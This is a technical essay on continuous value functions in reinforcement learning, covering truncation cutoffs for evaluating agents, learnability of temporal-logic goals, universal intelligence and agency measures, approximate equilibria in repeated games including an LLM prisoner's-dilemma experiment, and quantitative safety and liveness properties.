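Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the first step, then gets a reward of 1 forever after heads and 0 forever after tails. Its expected value is about 1/2, but a single run gives a score near 0 or near 1, however long it lasts. Even without this split, all rewards after step 600 are together worth at most 0.0024, so we learn almost nothing more about the value by continuing the run.

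Cutting one long run into 600-step pieces does not generally solve the problem. The second piece starts where the first one ended, and the agent may have learned something or broken something during the first. Later pieces measure the value from step 1 only if the agent and the environment have both returned to their starting condition.

Averaging over more runs cannot make up for short runs either, because after 60 steps more than half of the weight is still on later steps. For *ever pressed*, w(n) is 1 for every n, so this procedure never determines which agent is better.

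### Agents with equal values

If two agents have the same expected value, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring one better, however many runs the evaluator uses. More steps and more runs shrink the gap required to declare one better, but they also shrink the measured gap between these two agents.

The evaluator can use the runs to show that the difference between two agents is too small to matter, but not that they tie exactly, because agents that differ by a millionth would produce almost the same data. In the example, if the measured gap is 0, the true difference is at most 0.032 in either direction.

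An evaluator can repeat the test until one agent proves better and keep the total chance of error to at most 5% by allowing 2.5% at the first attempt, 1.25% at the second, and so on. If every attempt had its own 5% chance of error, those chances would accumulate. At each new attempt, the evaluator halves the required gap by adding about 69 steps per run and using slightly more than four times as many runs. If the agents differ, the evaluator eventually finds the better one with probability at least 95%. If they are equal, the testing most likely continues forever.

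### Which goals can be learned from a bounded number of samples

Finding a good policy is harder than comparing two agents, because a learning algorithm must choose among a vast number of policies. A value function is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can, for any tolerance e and failure probability δ, use a bounded number of samples to return a policy within e of the best achievable value with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples can depend on e, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, which the algorithm does not know.

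Yang and colleagues prove that every continuous value function is learnable in this sense if the environment has finitely many states. The proof uses their earlier construction, which gives a single reward at the cutoff H for tolerance e. A policy within e of the best for that reward is within 3e of the best under the original value function.

If a scoring program can compute the value function, a search program can find H. The search program runs the scoring program, with precision e/2, on every prefix of length 1, then length 2, and so on. If any run tries to read past the end of its prefix, the search moves on to the next length. It stops at the first length where no run does this. By the earlier argument about computable value functions, that length can serve as H.

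A learnable goal can still be far too expensive to learn. With two actions and three states, the 1% cutoff of 459 steps for g = 0.99 gives about 10³⁵⁷ prefixes, and the construction treats each one as a separate state. The definition requires only that the number of samples has some bound. (Ordinary discounted reward doesn't need this construction, since the current state is enough.)

The negative result concerns linear temporal logic, a language for yes-or-no goals built from words such as "next", "always", "until" and "eventually". *Ever pressed* and *never pressed* are both goals of this kind. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that such a goal is learnable if and only if it is always decided within some fixed number of steps. They also require the number of samples to grow only polynomially. A function with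 values 0 and 1 is continuous under the same condition, so for temporal-logic goals, learnability and continuity are equivalent.

The proof uses two environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. In both, an agent starts in a hall with a red lever and a blue lever. In the first environment, each pull of the red lever sends the agent to a garden with probability p, and each pull of the blue lever sends it to a cellar with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment, the levers' effects are swapped. Once the agent is in the garden or the cellar, it can never leave. Its goal is to reach the garden eventually.

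The best policy always pulls the correct lever and reaches the garden with probability 1, however small p is. But until the learner sees a lever work, the two environments look identical. No policy can be within e of the best in both of them if e is below 1/2, so a learner that has seen nothing fails at least half the time in one of them. The probability of seeing nothing in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the probability of failure at or below δ, the learner therefore needs

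½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The learner does not know p, so no fixed number of samples is always enough. The result holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state.

Discounted reward avoids this difficulty because the choice of lever matters little when p is tiny. If the garden gives a reward of 1 at every step, g = 0.99 and p is one in a million, the best policy is worth only about 0.0001. The agent will probably reach the garden only after the rewards have lost almost all their weight, so pulling either lever is nearly optimal.

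Yang and colleagues extend the proof to every goal without a fixed deadline. They show that each such goal has a history that repeats a loop forever, and an alternative ending that changes whether the goal is satisfied, however many times the loop has run. They then relabel the hall, garden and cellar so that the agent satisfies the goal exactly when it reaches the garden. The proof also covers *never pressed*, which has a best policy in every environment, although no fixed number of samples guarantees that a learner will come close to that policy.

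They also tested existing learning algorithms on this pair of environments with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. For each value, the chance of learning a near-best policy rose from 0 towards 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required many more samples. A known lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities would remove this difficulty by ruling out arbitrarily small values of p.

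Goals that use words like "eventually" become learnable if those words can expire. In geometric linear temporal logic, which Littman and others introduced in 2017, each such word has a fixed probability of expiring at every step, and the value of a history is the probability that it satisfies the goal before expiry. Yang and colleagues prove that these values are continuous. Once all the words expire at the same step, later steps no longer affect the value, so w(n) is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the probability that they all expire at a given step.

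With one word and a 1% chance of expiry, this bound gives a cutoff of 459 steps for a tolerance of 0.01. With five words that expire independently, q is 10⁻¹⁰ and the bound gives about 46 billion steps. The true cutoff may be much smaller, but this bound is too large to be of much practical use.

For value functions in general, continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give a function that is 0 for the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 for every other sequence. The function is discontinuous at that sequence, but an agent without memory in an environment with finitely many states has probability zero of producing it, because producing it requires keeping count of the a's. A learner can therefore return any memoryless policy and be correct without taking any samples. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in use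 that resembles this one.

### Scores over many environments

So far the evaluator has had one environment in mind. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, introduced in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), scores an agent across every computable environment whose total reward stays within a fixed bound. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight.

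The measure has no discount factor of its own and, as *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) explains, leaves any discounting to the environments. One environment may therefore give all its reward at step 10 and another at step ten billion. An environment may also give a reward of 1 for the first press of a button, whenever it comes. Its total reward is then *ever pressed*, which is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 otherwise.

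For a fixed agent in a fixed environment with non-negative rewards, the expected total reward after step n still falls to zero as n grows, because the overall total is finite. But how quickly it falls depends on the agent. An evaluator who has watched for 999,999 steps cannot distinguish an agent that first presses at step one million from one that never presses. Longer runs give better lower bounds on the score, but they don't show how far the score is above those bounds.

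Giving every environment the same list of discount weights solves this. Leike and Hutter (2015) do so in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, with rewards between 0 and 1. Ignoring the steps after n then changes an agent's value in any environment by at most those steps' share of the total weight. The same limit applies to the score, because the environments' own weights add up to at most 1. With g = 0.99, the evaluator can stop after 459 steps in every environment with an error of at most 0.01. More generally, any one continuous value function gives the same cutoff in all environments, because w(n) is found by comparing histories, regardless of how likely they are. This covers the functions that Wyeth and Hutter use in place of rewards.

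The evaluator must also leave out some environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes the measure because environments with complexity of at most 100 almost completely determine it, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Since the weights have a finite sum, for any tolerance there is a level of complexity beyond which the total weight is less than that tolerance. As with the cutoff for steps, this level need not be small. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, but this alone does not show that 100 is high enough, because the number of environments nearly doubles with each bit.

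Legg and Veness avoid this choice by drawing environments at random. They generate programs one random symbol at a time, so longer programs come up less often. They then average one agent's scores over the sample. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to these scores, however many environments exist. If each of the 10,000 runs in the earlier example used a newly drawn environment, the gap needed would still be about 0.032.

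Their test differs from the mathematical ideal in two ways. They discard programs that take more than 1,000 computation steps in any one round, since they cannot tell whether such a program will ever finish. They also count all rewards equally over runs of a fixed length. Geometric discounting would let them stop a run once little reward remained, but they reject it because it gives the least weight to the later rounds, when the agent has learned the most. Fixing the length removes the truncation error by definition, but makes the score depend on the length they choose.

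Even with a common discount, the score depends on the programming language used to define the lengths K(μ), or more precisely on the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter show that for a suitable machine, any chosen computable policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from it. With another machine, Hutter's idealized agent AIXI scores close to the minimum. Changing machines can therefore reverse a difference in scores, however precisely an evaluator has measured it.

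### One cutoff for many value functions

An evaluator may also be unsure which value function to use and want to score both agents under a set of candidates. Each continuous candidate has its own cutoff, but even a closed and bounded set of them may have no single cutoff that works for all of them. The earlier functions Uₖ, which are 1 if the agent presses the button at step k and 0 otherwise, form such a set.

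If the evaluator combines the candidates by a weighted average, continuity is preserved. For example, if Uₖ has weight 2⁻ᵏ, the average can change by at most 2⁻ⁿ after step n, so it is continuous and has a 1% cutoff of seven steps. Taking the highest value under any candidate can break continuity, because the highest of all the Uₖ is *ever pressed*, which is not continuous.

A common bound on the remaining spreads prevents this. Suppose some numbers b(n) fall to zero, and every candidate's w(n) is at most b(n). Then one cutoff works for all candidates. The highest value that any candidate assigns to a history is also continuous, because if no candidate's value can change by more than b(n) after step n, neither can the maximum. The same is true of the lowest value, which a cautious evaluator might prefer.

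By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, a closed and bounded set of continuous value functions is compact exactly when the functions share a bound on how much outcomes after step n can change a history's value, and that bound shrinks to zero as n grows. As before, there are finitely many actions and observations, and the distance between two functions is the largest difference between the values they give to the same history.

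We first assume that the common bound holds and consider any infinite list of candidates. We choose an n for which b(n) is small and pick one history for each of the finitely many prefixes of length n. We round each candidate's values at these histories to the nearest multiple of some small number c. Only finitely many patterns of rounded values are possible, so infinitely many candidates share a pattern. Any two of these differ by at most 2b(n) + c on every history. Repeating this with ever smaller b(n) and c gives a sublist of functions that converges, and its limit is in the set because the set is closed.

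Conversely, suppose the set is compact. For any e > 0, we can then choose finitely many members so that every member is within e of a chosen one. We take N to be the largest of the chosen members' cutoffs for e. After N steps, each chosen member has a spread of at most e, so every member has a spread of at most 3e. This holds for every e, which gives the common bound.

For example, an evaluator might know only that the discount factor is between 0.9 and 0.99. Then 0.99ⁿ is a bound for every factor in that range, and 459 steps are enough for a tolerance of 0.01. If the factor could be anything below 1, no single cutoff works, because the required run length grows without limit as the factor approaches 1.

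The evaluator can reuse the same runs for every candidate, but has to allow for more chances of error. The gap needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, as long as they share a cutoff. With 100 candidates, the number 80 in the formula for s becomes 8,000, and s rises from 0.0148 to 0.0212. If the truncation error is still at most 0.0024, the gap needed rises from about 0.032 to 0.045. With a million candidates, it would be about 0.063.

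### Kosoy's agency measure

Legg and Hutter's measure takes the rewards as given. Kosoy's research plan, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), proposes a measure that instead searches for the goal that best explains what an agent does. The search covers all pairs of a computable utility function U, with values from 0 to 1, and a universal machine M, which determines how probable the agent considers each environment. For a policy π, each pair contributes

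(length of the shortest program for a policy that does at least as well as π) − (length of the shortest description of U and M)

A program does "at least as well" as π if its expected value of U, under the probabilities from M, is at least as high as π's. The agency score of π is the least upper bound of these differences. It is high if π pursues a simple goal so well that only complicated policies can match it. For example, if U and M take 120 bits to describe and the shortest program that does at least as well as π has 500 bits, the difference for this pair is 380 bits.

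The subtraction answers an old objection to inferring goals from behaviour, which is that any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. Describing such a function takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so the pair contributes about zero.

According to Kosoy, AIXI has an infinite agency score, while a computable policy cannot score much more than the length of its shortest program. Changing the reference machine used to measure program lengths changes the score by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter's measure has no comparable guarantee, which is one reason Kosoy proposed a different one.

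Every utility function in the search is computable and therefore continuous, so each has its own cutoff. But the search includes all the functions Uₖ, so no single cutoff works for the whole class.

Any computable policy π does at least as well as itself, so the first length is at most that of the shortest program for π. After the subtraction, any pair with a longer description than that program contributes a negative amount. Only finitely many utility functions can therefore produce a positive score, and finitely many continuous functions always share a cutoff.

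But this shared cutoff can be enormous. A short program can print a huge number k, as in de Blanc's proof, so Uₖ can have a short description and a cutoff of k. As the length of the program for π grows, the cutoff that covers all the remaining functions grows faster than any computable function of that length. An evaluator could not use this cutoff in practice, or even calculate it in general.

The measure also compares expected values exactly. A short program that ties with π counts as doing at least as well, but a shortfall of even a billionth would exclude it, which can change the score by hundreds of bits. Finite runs cannot settle such comparisons, just as they cannot confirm that two agents are equal. A practical version would probably also have to count policies whose expected value falls short of π's by less than some tolerance.

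### Does behaviour reveal the value function?

If an agent scores very highly, we might hope to infer its utility function from its policy. Kosoy conjectured that this is possible locally when the probabilities are known. In the conjecture, a policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂, meaning that it maximizes the expected value of each. Every history would then have a prefix such that U₁ = αU₂ + β for all histories with that prefix, where α > 0 and both α and β may depend on the prefix.

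The conjecture is false as stated. Frank_R, in *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, asked whether one could change a utility function far from the optimal policy without affecting which policy is best. Kosoy agreed and gave a simple construction in which U₂ equals U₁, except that U₂ is 0 after some action the best policy never takes. The policy is still best for U₂, since the change only makes an unused option worse. But U₂ is constant after that action, so if U₁ varies there, no α and β can match the two functions.

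Kosoy suggested several repairs. One is to compare the functions only on histories the policy can produce. Another is to require the policy to be best even after actions it would never take. A third is to let utility depend only on observations, so that nobody can attach a penalty directly to an unused action.

Restricting utility to observations is not enough. Suppose an agent watches a lamp, and let k be the number of steps before the lamp first goes dark. Define two utility functions, U₁ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and U₂ = 1 − 3⁻ᵏ, with both equal to 1 if the lamp never goes dark. The agent gives probability 3/4 to an environment in which holding a switch keeps the lamp lit and releasing it turns the lamp off. It divides the remaining 1/4 among all other computable environments.

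Holding the switch forever is best for both functions. Let x be the most value that can still be lost after n lit steps, which is 2⁻ⁿ for U₁ and 3⁻ⁿ for U₂. Releasing the switch loses x with probability at least 3/4, so its expected value is at most 1 − 3x/4. Holding it forever loses nothing with probability at least 3/4 and never loses more than x, so its expected value is at least 1 − x/4.

Yet the functions do not agree up to scale near the history in which the lamp stays lit. Matching them at that history and at one in which the lamp goes out after n lit steps requires α = (3/2)ⁿ, which is about 58 for n = 10 and 86 for n = 11, so no single α works for every history with a given prefix. The example doesn't rule out a version of the conjecture for highly agentic policies, because its policy is very simple and so has a low agency score. Kosoy still thinks some other version may be true.

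The argument for holding the switch doesn't depend on how fast x shrinks. It also works if the value is 1 − 1/(k + 1), which has a 1% cutoff of 99 steps, compared with seven for U₁ and five for U₂. By choosing a slower rate, we can make the cutoff as long as we like without changing the agent's behaviour. So even an evaluator who knows the agent's complete policy, and knows that it is optimal, may be unable to tell how long the cutoff is.

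## When several agents respond to one another

So far, each agent has faced an environment with fixed rules, where an agent that plans only up to the cutoff for a tolerance e loses at most e compared with the best policy. This is no longer true when the environment contains other agents that choose their own policies, because outcomes too distant to matter to anyone's value can still determine what everyone does in the first round.

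### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players meet in every round. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and both then see what happened. A player's payoff for the round is as follows.

| Player's own choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In any round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player's value is the sum of its payoffs with geometric weights that sum to 1, so mutual cooperation forever has value 3 and w(n) is 5gⁿ.

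If we fix one player's policy, the other player has an ordinary single-agent problem. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise its expected value by changing only its own policy. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect if this holds after every prefix, including prefixes that the two policies would never produce. Subgame perfection rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

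Suppose first that both players know the game ends after round 50. Both defect in round 50 because no later round can reward cooperation. Cooperating in round 49 wouldn't change what happens in round 50, so both defect in round 49 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so both players defect from round 1 onward.

Even without the requirement about unreached prefixes, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome for any known number of rounds, whether 50 or 50 billion. If either player ever cooperated, there would be a last round in which one did. A player who cooperated in that round could instead defect then and in every later round, which would gain something at once and lose nothing afterwards.

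Now suppose the game never ends, and both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Following this plan is worth 3. A player that defects gets 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, for a value of

(1 − g) × 5 + g × 1 = 5 − 4g

This is no more than 3 when g is at least 1/2. The punishment is also credible, because a player facing permanent defection gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So for g ≥ 1/2, the cooperative plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Constant defection is also one, so an endless game does not guarantee cooperation.

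With g = 0.9, what happens after round 50 can change a player's value by at most 5 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.026. But announcing that the game will end after round 50 removes the equilibrium with value 3 and leaves only the one with value 1.

### Approximate equilibria survive truncation

Fudenberg and Levine (1983), in *Subgame-perfect equilibria of finite- and infinite-horizon games*, resolve this conflict by considering approximate equilibria. They assume continuity at infinity, which here means that w(n) falls to zero for every player's value function.

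In a subgame-perfect e-equilibrium, no player can gain more than e by changing its policy after any prefix. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the subgame-perfect equilibria of the infinite game are limits of subgame-perfect e-equilibria of truncated games, as the number of rounds grows and e shrinks to zero.

To sketch a proof for finitely many actions, we truncate the game after n rounds by assuming that play then continues in one fixed way, whatever the players have done. This changes the payoff of any history by at most w(n).

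- **From the infinite game to truncated games.** Suppose some policies form an equilibrium of the infinite game. No change of policy gains anything there. Truncation can lower the value of following the original policy by w(n) and raise the value of the alternative by w(n), so a player of the truncated game can gain at most 2w(n). The same policies are therefore a 2w(n)-equilibrium of the truncated game, and 2w(n) falls to zero.
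- **From truncated games to the infinite game.** Suppose that e-equilibria of longer and longer truncated games, with e shrinking to zero, converge to some limit policies. If these were not an equilibrium, some player could gain an amount d above zero after some prefix. Expected values depend continuously on the policies, so in every sufficiently long truncated game the same change would gain at least d/2. But e eventually falls below d/2, which is a contradiction.

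We can calculate the gain exactly for the cooperative plan with g = 0.9 and 50 rounds. The best time to defect is round 50, when no punishment can follow. This raises the payoff for that round from 3 to 5, and the round has weight 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹, so the gain is

2 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.00115

Defecting in round 49 gains only about 0.00013, because the punishment in round 50 cancels most of it. The cooperative plan is therefore a 0.00115-equilibrium of the 50-round game. It is not an exact equilibrium, which would allow no gain at all, because an agent can still gain 0.00115 by defecting in round 50. But if the agents all defect in round 50 anyway, defecting in round 49 goes unpunished, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

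An evaluator who can analyse only a truncated game should therefore look for e-equilibria with e = 2w(n). These include every equilibrium of the endless game, but may include other plans. For example, with g = 0.49, defecting at once is worth 3.04 in the endless game, so the cooperative plan is not an equilibrium. The plan is still an e-equilibrium of the seven-round game, where the largest gain from deviating is about 0.054 and 2w(7) is about 0.068, but not of the eight-round game, where the gain is about 0.047 and 2w(8) is about 0.033.

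### When the gain is measured

The gain is 0.00115 when measured from the start of the game. A player that has reached round 50 chooses between 3 and 5. If we rescale the weights from round 50 onwards so that they sum to 1, the gain is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. It would be the same in the last round of a game of any length.

Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, study the stricter requirement that every action be within e of the best when evaluated at the time it is chosen. The cooperative plan fails this requirement for any e below 0.2, however many rounds the truncated game has. A player that commits to a plan at the start gives up almost nothing by cooperating throughout, but one that reconsiders in every round has a strong reason to defect at the end.

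### When a known last round does little harm

A known ending does not always change the outcome so much. In Rubinstein's bargaining game, two players divide a sum of 1 and take turns proposing a split. Each rejection multiplies the value of any later payoff by g. In the last round, the proposer can take everything. In any earlier round, the proposer must offer the other player g times what that player would get by proposing next.

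With g = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.524 in a 50-round game and 0.529 in a 51-round game. The endless game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the first proposer gets 1/(1 + g), or about 0.526. The truncated game approximates the endless game well here because all its approximate equilibria give nearly the same split when the game is long and e is small. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation and defection both remain approximate equilibria however long the game is.

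Fudenberg and Levine (2008) consider other ways of simplifying a game, such as restricting prices to a fine grid. *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a game's equilibria to be limits of approximate equilibria of games with fewer policies.

### Whether an equilibrium exists

The limit argument also shows that an equilibrium exists. If players may randomize, every truncated game with finitely many players and actions has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. By compactness, some sequence of these equilibria converges as the games get longer, and its limit is an equilibrium of the infinite game. He and Sun (2020) credit the finite simultaneous-move case to Selten in 1965 and the infinite case to Fudenberg and Levine. Without continuity at infinity, even a one-player game may have no equilibrium, as in *late button*, which has no best policy.

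If players take turns and have infinitely many actions, an exact equilibrium may not exist, but continuity at infinity still guarantees approximate ones when payoffs are bounded. In a game truncated to n rounds, we can work backwards from the last round, choosing at each step an action whose payoff to the player moving is within e/n of the supremum. These losses add up to at most e, so the resulting policies form an (e + 2w(n))-equilibrium of the infinite game.

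Backward induction works only if the game has a first round as well as a last one. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues give an example with an infinite past, in which a player's policy is to choose 0 if it has chosen 1 at every earlier stage, and 1 otherwise. No history fits this policy. If the player had always chosen 1, it should have chosen 0 at some earlier stage. If it chose 0 at some stage, it must have chosen 1 at every stage before that, and the same contradiction arises among those stages. They therefore use compactness instead to prove that an equilibrium exists when the payoffs and the rule for whose turn it is are both continuous.

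### Checking one change at a time

Confirming that a plan is an equilibrium in principle requires comparing it with every other policy a player could adopt. The one-step deviation check is much shorter, testing after each prefix whether a player could gain by changing its next action and then returning to its original policy. If no player can ever gain this way, the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces the idea to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, which concerns a single decision maker.

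For the cooperative plan, there are only two kinds of prefix to check. With g = 0.9:

- If nobody has defected, following the plan is worth 3 and defecting once is worth 5 − 4g = 1.4.
- If somebody has defected, following the plan is worth 1 from then on and cooperating once is worth 0.9.

Neither change pays, so no longer series of changes pays either.

This conclusion depends on continuity at infinity. Suppose a plan passes the check, but after some prefix a player could gain d > 0 by switching to another policy. We choose n large enough that w(n) < d, and let the player follow the new policy until round n, then return to the old one. Returning reduces the gain by at most w(n), so the gain is still positive.

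The player now departs from its old policy in only finitely many rounds. In the last of these, it changes one action and then returns to the old policy, which by assumption does not raise its value. We can therefore undo that change without lowering the player's value. Undoing the remaining changes in the same way, from last to first, restores the old policy. This is a contradiction, because the player's value started above the old policy's and never fell.

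The check can fail if payoffs are not continuous at infinity. Suppose both players care only about their long-run average payoff and always cooperate, whatever has happened before. Defecting in one round doesn't change the average, so the plan passes the check. But a player that defects forever raises its average from 3 to 5. The check misses this gain because no finite number of defections changes the average.

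*Never pressed* gives an example with one agent. If the agent's policy is to press the button at every step, waiting once makes no difference, because the agent will press at the next step anyway. The policy passes the check with a value of 0, even though waiting forever is worth 1.

Upper semicontinuity guarantees a best policy, but it is not enough for the one-step check, as *Never pressed* shows. The check needs the other half of continuity, lower semicontinuity, which means that the value of a history is never above the limit of the values of histories that converge to it. If the value function is also bounded, then whenever infinitely many changes produce a gain, finitely many can produce part of it, and the rest of the proof works as before. *Late button* is lower semicontinuous. It has no best policy, and the check correctly rejects every policy.

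### Truncation in a proof about AI agents

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, uses truncation to study AI agents in endless games with discounted payoffs. Each agent has a finite list of policies its opponent might be following and updates their probabilities as it observes the opponent's actions. It then draws one policy at random according to these probabilities and chooses a best response to that policy.

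The main assumptions are that the list includes the opponent's real policy, that observation eventually rules out any candidate that would call for a different response, and that the payoffs are not of a type that makes learning and good play incompatible. Kang proves that, under these assumptions, the agents' behaviour eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

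An agent may correctly predict what will happen but be wrong about how its opponent would respond to an action the agent never takes. The proof handles such errors in three steps.

1. It truncates the game at a round after which little weight remains. For payoffs between 0 and 1, g = 0.9 and a final tolerance of 0.1, the proof allows a truncation error of 0.0125, which requires 42 rounds.
2. It changes the policies at prefixes that the agents never reach, so that any agent that deviates meets the response it expected. If the agents' predictions are exactly right, this turns their policies into an approximate equilibrium of the truncated game without changing what happens. A compactness argument extends the result to predictions that are only nearly right.
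3. It extends the policies beyond the last round in any way at all. Little weight remains there, so this can add only slightly to what an agent could gain by deviating.

As in Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, the approximation is essential, since an arbitrary continuation would not preserve an exact equilibrium.

Kang also tested three methods on the language model Qwen 3.5-27B, with two copies of the model playing each other. In the first, the model chose an action directly. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next action and responded to it. In the third, it chose a likely policy for the opponent and simulated future rounds to find a good response. The prompts described a cooperative plan and told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it.

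In rounds 190 to 200 of a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, the third method followed the cooperative plan 99.5% of the time, while predicting the next action and choosing directly never did. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the third method followed the plan 72.7% of the time, compared with 15% for predicting the next action and 0% for choosing directly.

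A method that predicts only the next action in effect truncates the game after one round, so its failure to sustain cooperation fits the theory. The third method's result is weaker evidence about the model itself, because the prompt supplied the cooperative plan and the method explicitly searched future rounds. It shows that an agent can sustain cooperation when it expects cooperation and takes later rounds into account.

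### Stopping without a known last round

An evaluator can truncate a game to estimate its value, but should not infer the players' incentives from a game whose last round the players know. With g = 0.9, recording only the first 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma misses at most 0.026 of a player's value, provided that the players expect the game to continue. If they know that only those 50 rounds count towards a score they care about, they are in effect playing a 50-round game, even if the interaction continues.

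A random ending keeps a run finite without a last round that players can foresee. Kang guarantees 200 rounds and then continues after each round with probability 0.75. From round 200 onwards, this probability has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.75, which is above the 1/2 needed for cooperation in the earlier example. An average of three more rounds follow round 200. In Kang's game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 0. A player that defects in round 200 gains 2 at once but loses 3 in each later round under permanent punishment, for an average net loss of 7.

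An evaluator can reproduce a discount factor of 0.9 from the first round by ending the game with probability 0.1 after every round and counting all payoffs equally. The game reaches round t with probability 0.9ᵗ⁻¹, so one tenth of a run's total payoff has the same expected value as the normalized discounted sum. But if the players already discount future payoffs by 0.9, the random ending lowers their effective discount factor to 0.81, and the evaluator would be testing less patient players than intended.

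## What to do when the value function fails the test

Continuity rules out some goals that people have, such as eventually pressing a button or never pressing it. Someone who wants to judge an agent by such a goal can argue that the condition is too strict, or settle for a weaker guarantee that still holds for that goal.

### Does continuity exclude sensible preferences?

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski objects to requiring that utility functions be computable, and therefore continuous. His main example is *ever pressed*, the preference that the button be pressed, no matter when. This preference is easy to state, and nothing about it looks irrational. Demski wants a theory that allows as many coherent preferences as possible, to avoid excluding some that humans have.

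He blames the assumption that utility belongs to complete descriptions of the world, such as infinite histories. He prefers the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "I press the button tomorrow". The only requirement on the utilities is that if an event can happen in two ways, its utility must be the average of their utilities, weighted by how probable each way is given the event.

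Suppose an observer gives probability 1/2 to the agent never pressing, 1/4 to a first press at step 1, 1/8 to a first press at step 2, and so on. After n steps without a press, the probability of an eventual press is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is also the expected value of *ever pressed*. It falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one step, 1/5 after two and 1/1,025 after ten. A program can calculate all these expected values, even though *ever pressed* is not computable.

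In the comments on *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy calls discontinuous utility functions "strange and poorly motivated" and notes that they may leave an agent without a best policy. She later added a counterexample to the idea that expected values stay computable. In it, someone picks a random program, and a machine presses the button at step n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The probability of every prefix is computable. But the probability that the button is ever pressed equals the probability that a random program halts, Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision.

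When no best policy exists, Demski proposes aiming for a bound on the agent's losses, though he expects this to be harder for utilities than for beliefs. He also concedes that the kind of agent he favours could put off pressing the button forever if delay brought a real benefit.

Demski seems right that a preference can be coherent without being continuous. *Ever pressed* even has a best policy in every environment. But his framework does not give an evaluator a cutoff that depends only on the goal. With the probabilities above, the estimate falls below 1% after seven steps without a press. If the observer instead spreads the same 1/2 over first-press times t in proportion to 1/(t(t + 1)), the estimate after n steps without a press is 1/(n + 2), which takes 98 steps to reach 1%. With either set of probabilities, the observer would be badly wrong about an agent that first presses at step 1,000.

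The framework also allows beliefs that stay the same as the agent waits. Demski notes that the framework does not require countable additivity, the rule that the probability of at least one event in an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, an observer can give probability 0 to a first press at each particular step and 1/2 to a press at some step. The observer's estimate that a press will ever happen then stays at 1/2 however long the agent waits.

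### Settling for half of continuity

A finite run can refute *never pressed* but cannot confirm it, and the reverse is true of *ever pressed*. In program verification, *never pressed* is called a safety property, meaning a yes-or-no property whose violation always shows within finitely many steps. *Ever pressed* is a liveness property, meaning one that no finite run can rule out. Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that every yes-or-no property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "press the button eventually but never sound the alarm" combines a safety property about the alarm with a liveness property about the button.

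An evaluator can check the safety part by watching for violations. To check the liveness part, the evaluator usually needs an argument about how the agent works, such as finding a whole number that falls at every step and cannot go below zero. If an agent's program counts down from 1,000 and presses the button at zero, a person can tell from reading the program, without watching it run, that the agent will press the button.

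Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, extend these ideas to functions with many values. They call a value function safe if, whenever a history is worth less than some threshold v, a finite prefix of it already limits the value to less than v. They prove that safety is equivalent to upper semicontinuity. A value function is co-safe if, whenever a history is worth more than v, a finite prefix already guarantees a value greater than v.

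The examples concern the time a computer takes to grant requests. The shortest response time is safe, because one quick response sets a permanent upper limit on it. The longest is co-safe, because one slow response sets a permanent lower limit on it. The average is neither, because after any finite run it could still end up anywhere from zero to infinity.

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) shows that a function is both safe and co-safe exactly when it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for any tolerance, one prefix length is enough to determine the value of every history to within that tolerance. The paper also shows that when a finite automaton computes the value function, a program can test whether the function is safe, even if it is a long-run average, though the test may need memory exponential in the automaton's size.

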